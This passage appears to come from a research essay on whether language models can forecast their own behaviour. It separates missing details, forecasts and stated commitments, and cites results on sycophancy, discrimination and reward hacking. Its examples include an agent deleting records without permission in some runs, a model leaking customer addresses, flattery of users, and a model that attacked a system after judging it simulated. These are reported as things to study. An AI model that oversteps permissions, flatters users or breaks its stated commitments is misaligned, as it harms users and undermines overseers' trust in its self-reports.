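1. Small details of a situation can change what a model does.
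2. A question about the situation mentions only some of these details.
3. If the model would act one way given some of the missing details and another way given others, the question has no single correct answer.
4. A model that fails to give the correct answer to such a question hasn't shown that it lacks self-knowledge.

Very small details can change what a model does. In the example from Karvonen and colleagues, the names of two parameters largely determined whether Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code, so whether the model would describe the function correctly had no single answer until someone chose the names.

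One reply is that the model could give a conditional answer. Suppose a developer asks an assistant whether it would give a customer's address to a caller who claims to be from the police. The assistant might say that it would only if the caller supplied a case number. To answer accurately, it has to know which missing detail matters, and that is valuable self-knowledge. "It depends" would be true but tell the developer almost nothing. The developer can also supply the missing details by specifying a set of situations. "In how many of these 20 conversations would you give out the address?" has a definite answer, apart from variation due to sampling.

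Blandfort and Pawar checked whether missing details explained their models' poor forecasts. A model given the description "a user pushes back on a correct answer" may forecast its behaviour accurately for conversations unlike those in the test. To test this, the researchers used new scenarios that another model had written from the same short descriptions. If the forecasts were about situations like these, they should have matched the models' behaviour in them better than in the original test.

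In preliminary data, forecasts correlated more strongly with behaviour in the new scenarios than in the original test only for discrimination (0.53 versus 0.35). For reward hacking, the correlation was lower in the new scenarios (−0.02) than in the original test (0.18). For sycophancy, the correlations were all close to zero. The check isn't conclusive, because the scenarios show how a different model pictured the situation, and the tested model may have pictured something else.

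The researchers also tried telling models how a test worked, including what counted as the behaviour, without showing them any of its questions. This did not improve the models' forecasts, but showing them the questions did, so details matter. On the single-exchange tests, however, the forecasts were only modestly accurate even when the models had every relevant detail. Vague questions explain some failures, particularly when someone asks about a whole area of conduct in one sentence, but not the failures that remained when the models had those details.

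### Predicting and deciding

An answer such as "I would not leak the documents" may be closer to a decision than a forecast, though all of these arguments treat it as a forecast. The philosopher Richard Moran pointed out that someone asked whether she will come to a party normally decides whether to go, rather than consulting her attendance record. When she says "I'll be there", she knows what she will do because she has just decided to do it.

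The decision theorist Isaac Levi went further and argued that people can't predict a choice while they are still deliberating about it. On his view, someone who is deciding whether to resign can't also assign a probability to her resignation, because that would treat an open choice as an event to wait for. Other decision theorists disagree, and everyday life gives them some support. A smoker can consider whether to have another cigarette while being fairly sure that she will have it. But even if she can do both at once, predicting whether she will smoke is different from deciding whether to.

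Language models similarly tend to answer questions about "you" with a policy and questions about typical assistants with a frequency. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about the same test items both ways, models gave exactly zero for themselves and a higher figure for agents in general in 27% of the pairs, and the reverse in 3%. Such answers are hard to reconcile if both are forecasts about similar systems, but they are compatible if one states a policy and the other estimates a frequency. A surgeon can likewise be committed to never leaving an instrument inside a patient while knowing that surgeons sometimes do.

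Nobody has shown that a model makes decisions in Moran's sense when it writes such a sentence. Even so, the sentence can be more informative than a forecast from past behaviour if it influences what the model does later. Suppose an agent has deleted old records without permission in 20% of earlier runs, but its current plan begins with a promise to ask for approval before deleting anything. The plan stays in the context window, so every later step takes it as input, and the 20% figure, which comes from runs without such a plan, may be too high. A stated decision can also be useful in a new kind of situation, where there is no record of past behaviour. It then gives some evidence of how the model weighs the reasons on each side, provided that it will weigh them the same way when it acts.

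A promise a model makes in one conversation has no effect on the next unless someone copies it there. Without that copy, the promise is much less informative about what the model will do. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, stated intentions about sycophancy predicted behaviour only within the same conversation. Many developers face this problem because they interview a model in one setting and deploy it in another.

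Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who sincerely resolves to stop but later returns to the table. His earlier resolution won't keep him from gambling unless he makes it again, and a friend deciding whether to lend him money should look at his record. A deployed model may be worse off than the gambler because it may not remember its earlier resolutions, as he does.

A commitment is also weak evidence of how a model will behave when it makes no deliberate choice. For example, a model may flatter a user without considering whether to. A commitment can also fail because the model doesn't recognise that it applies. The Claude model that said it would stop if the system under attack were real kept concluding that the system was simulated.

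Developers can ask a model for a commitment and a forecast separately, for example "What is your policy on giving out customers' addresses?" and "In how many of 100 conversations like this one would an address get out?" The distinction also affects how they should respond to a false answer. Suppose a model says that it won't give out addresses and then does so in 5% of conversations. If the statement was a forecast, the developer could correct it by training the model to say 5%. If it was a commitment, the developer should correct the behaviour instead, because training the model to say 5% would not make customers any safer.
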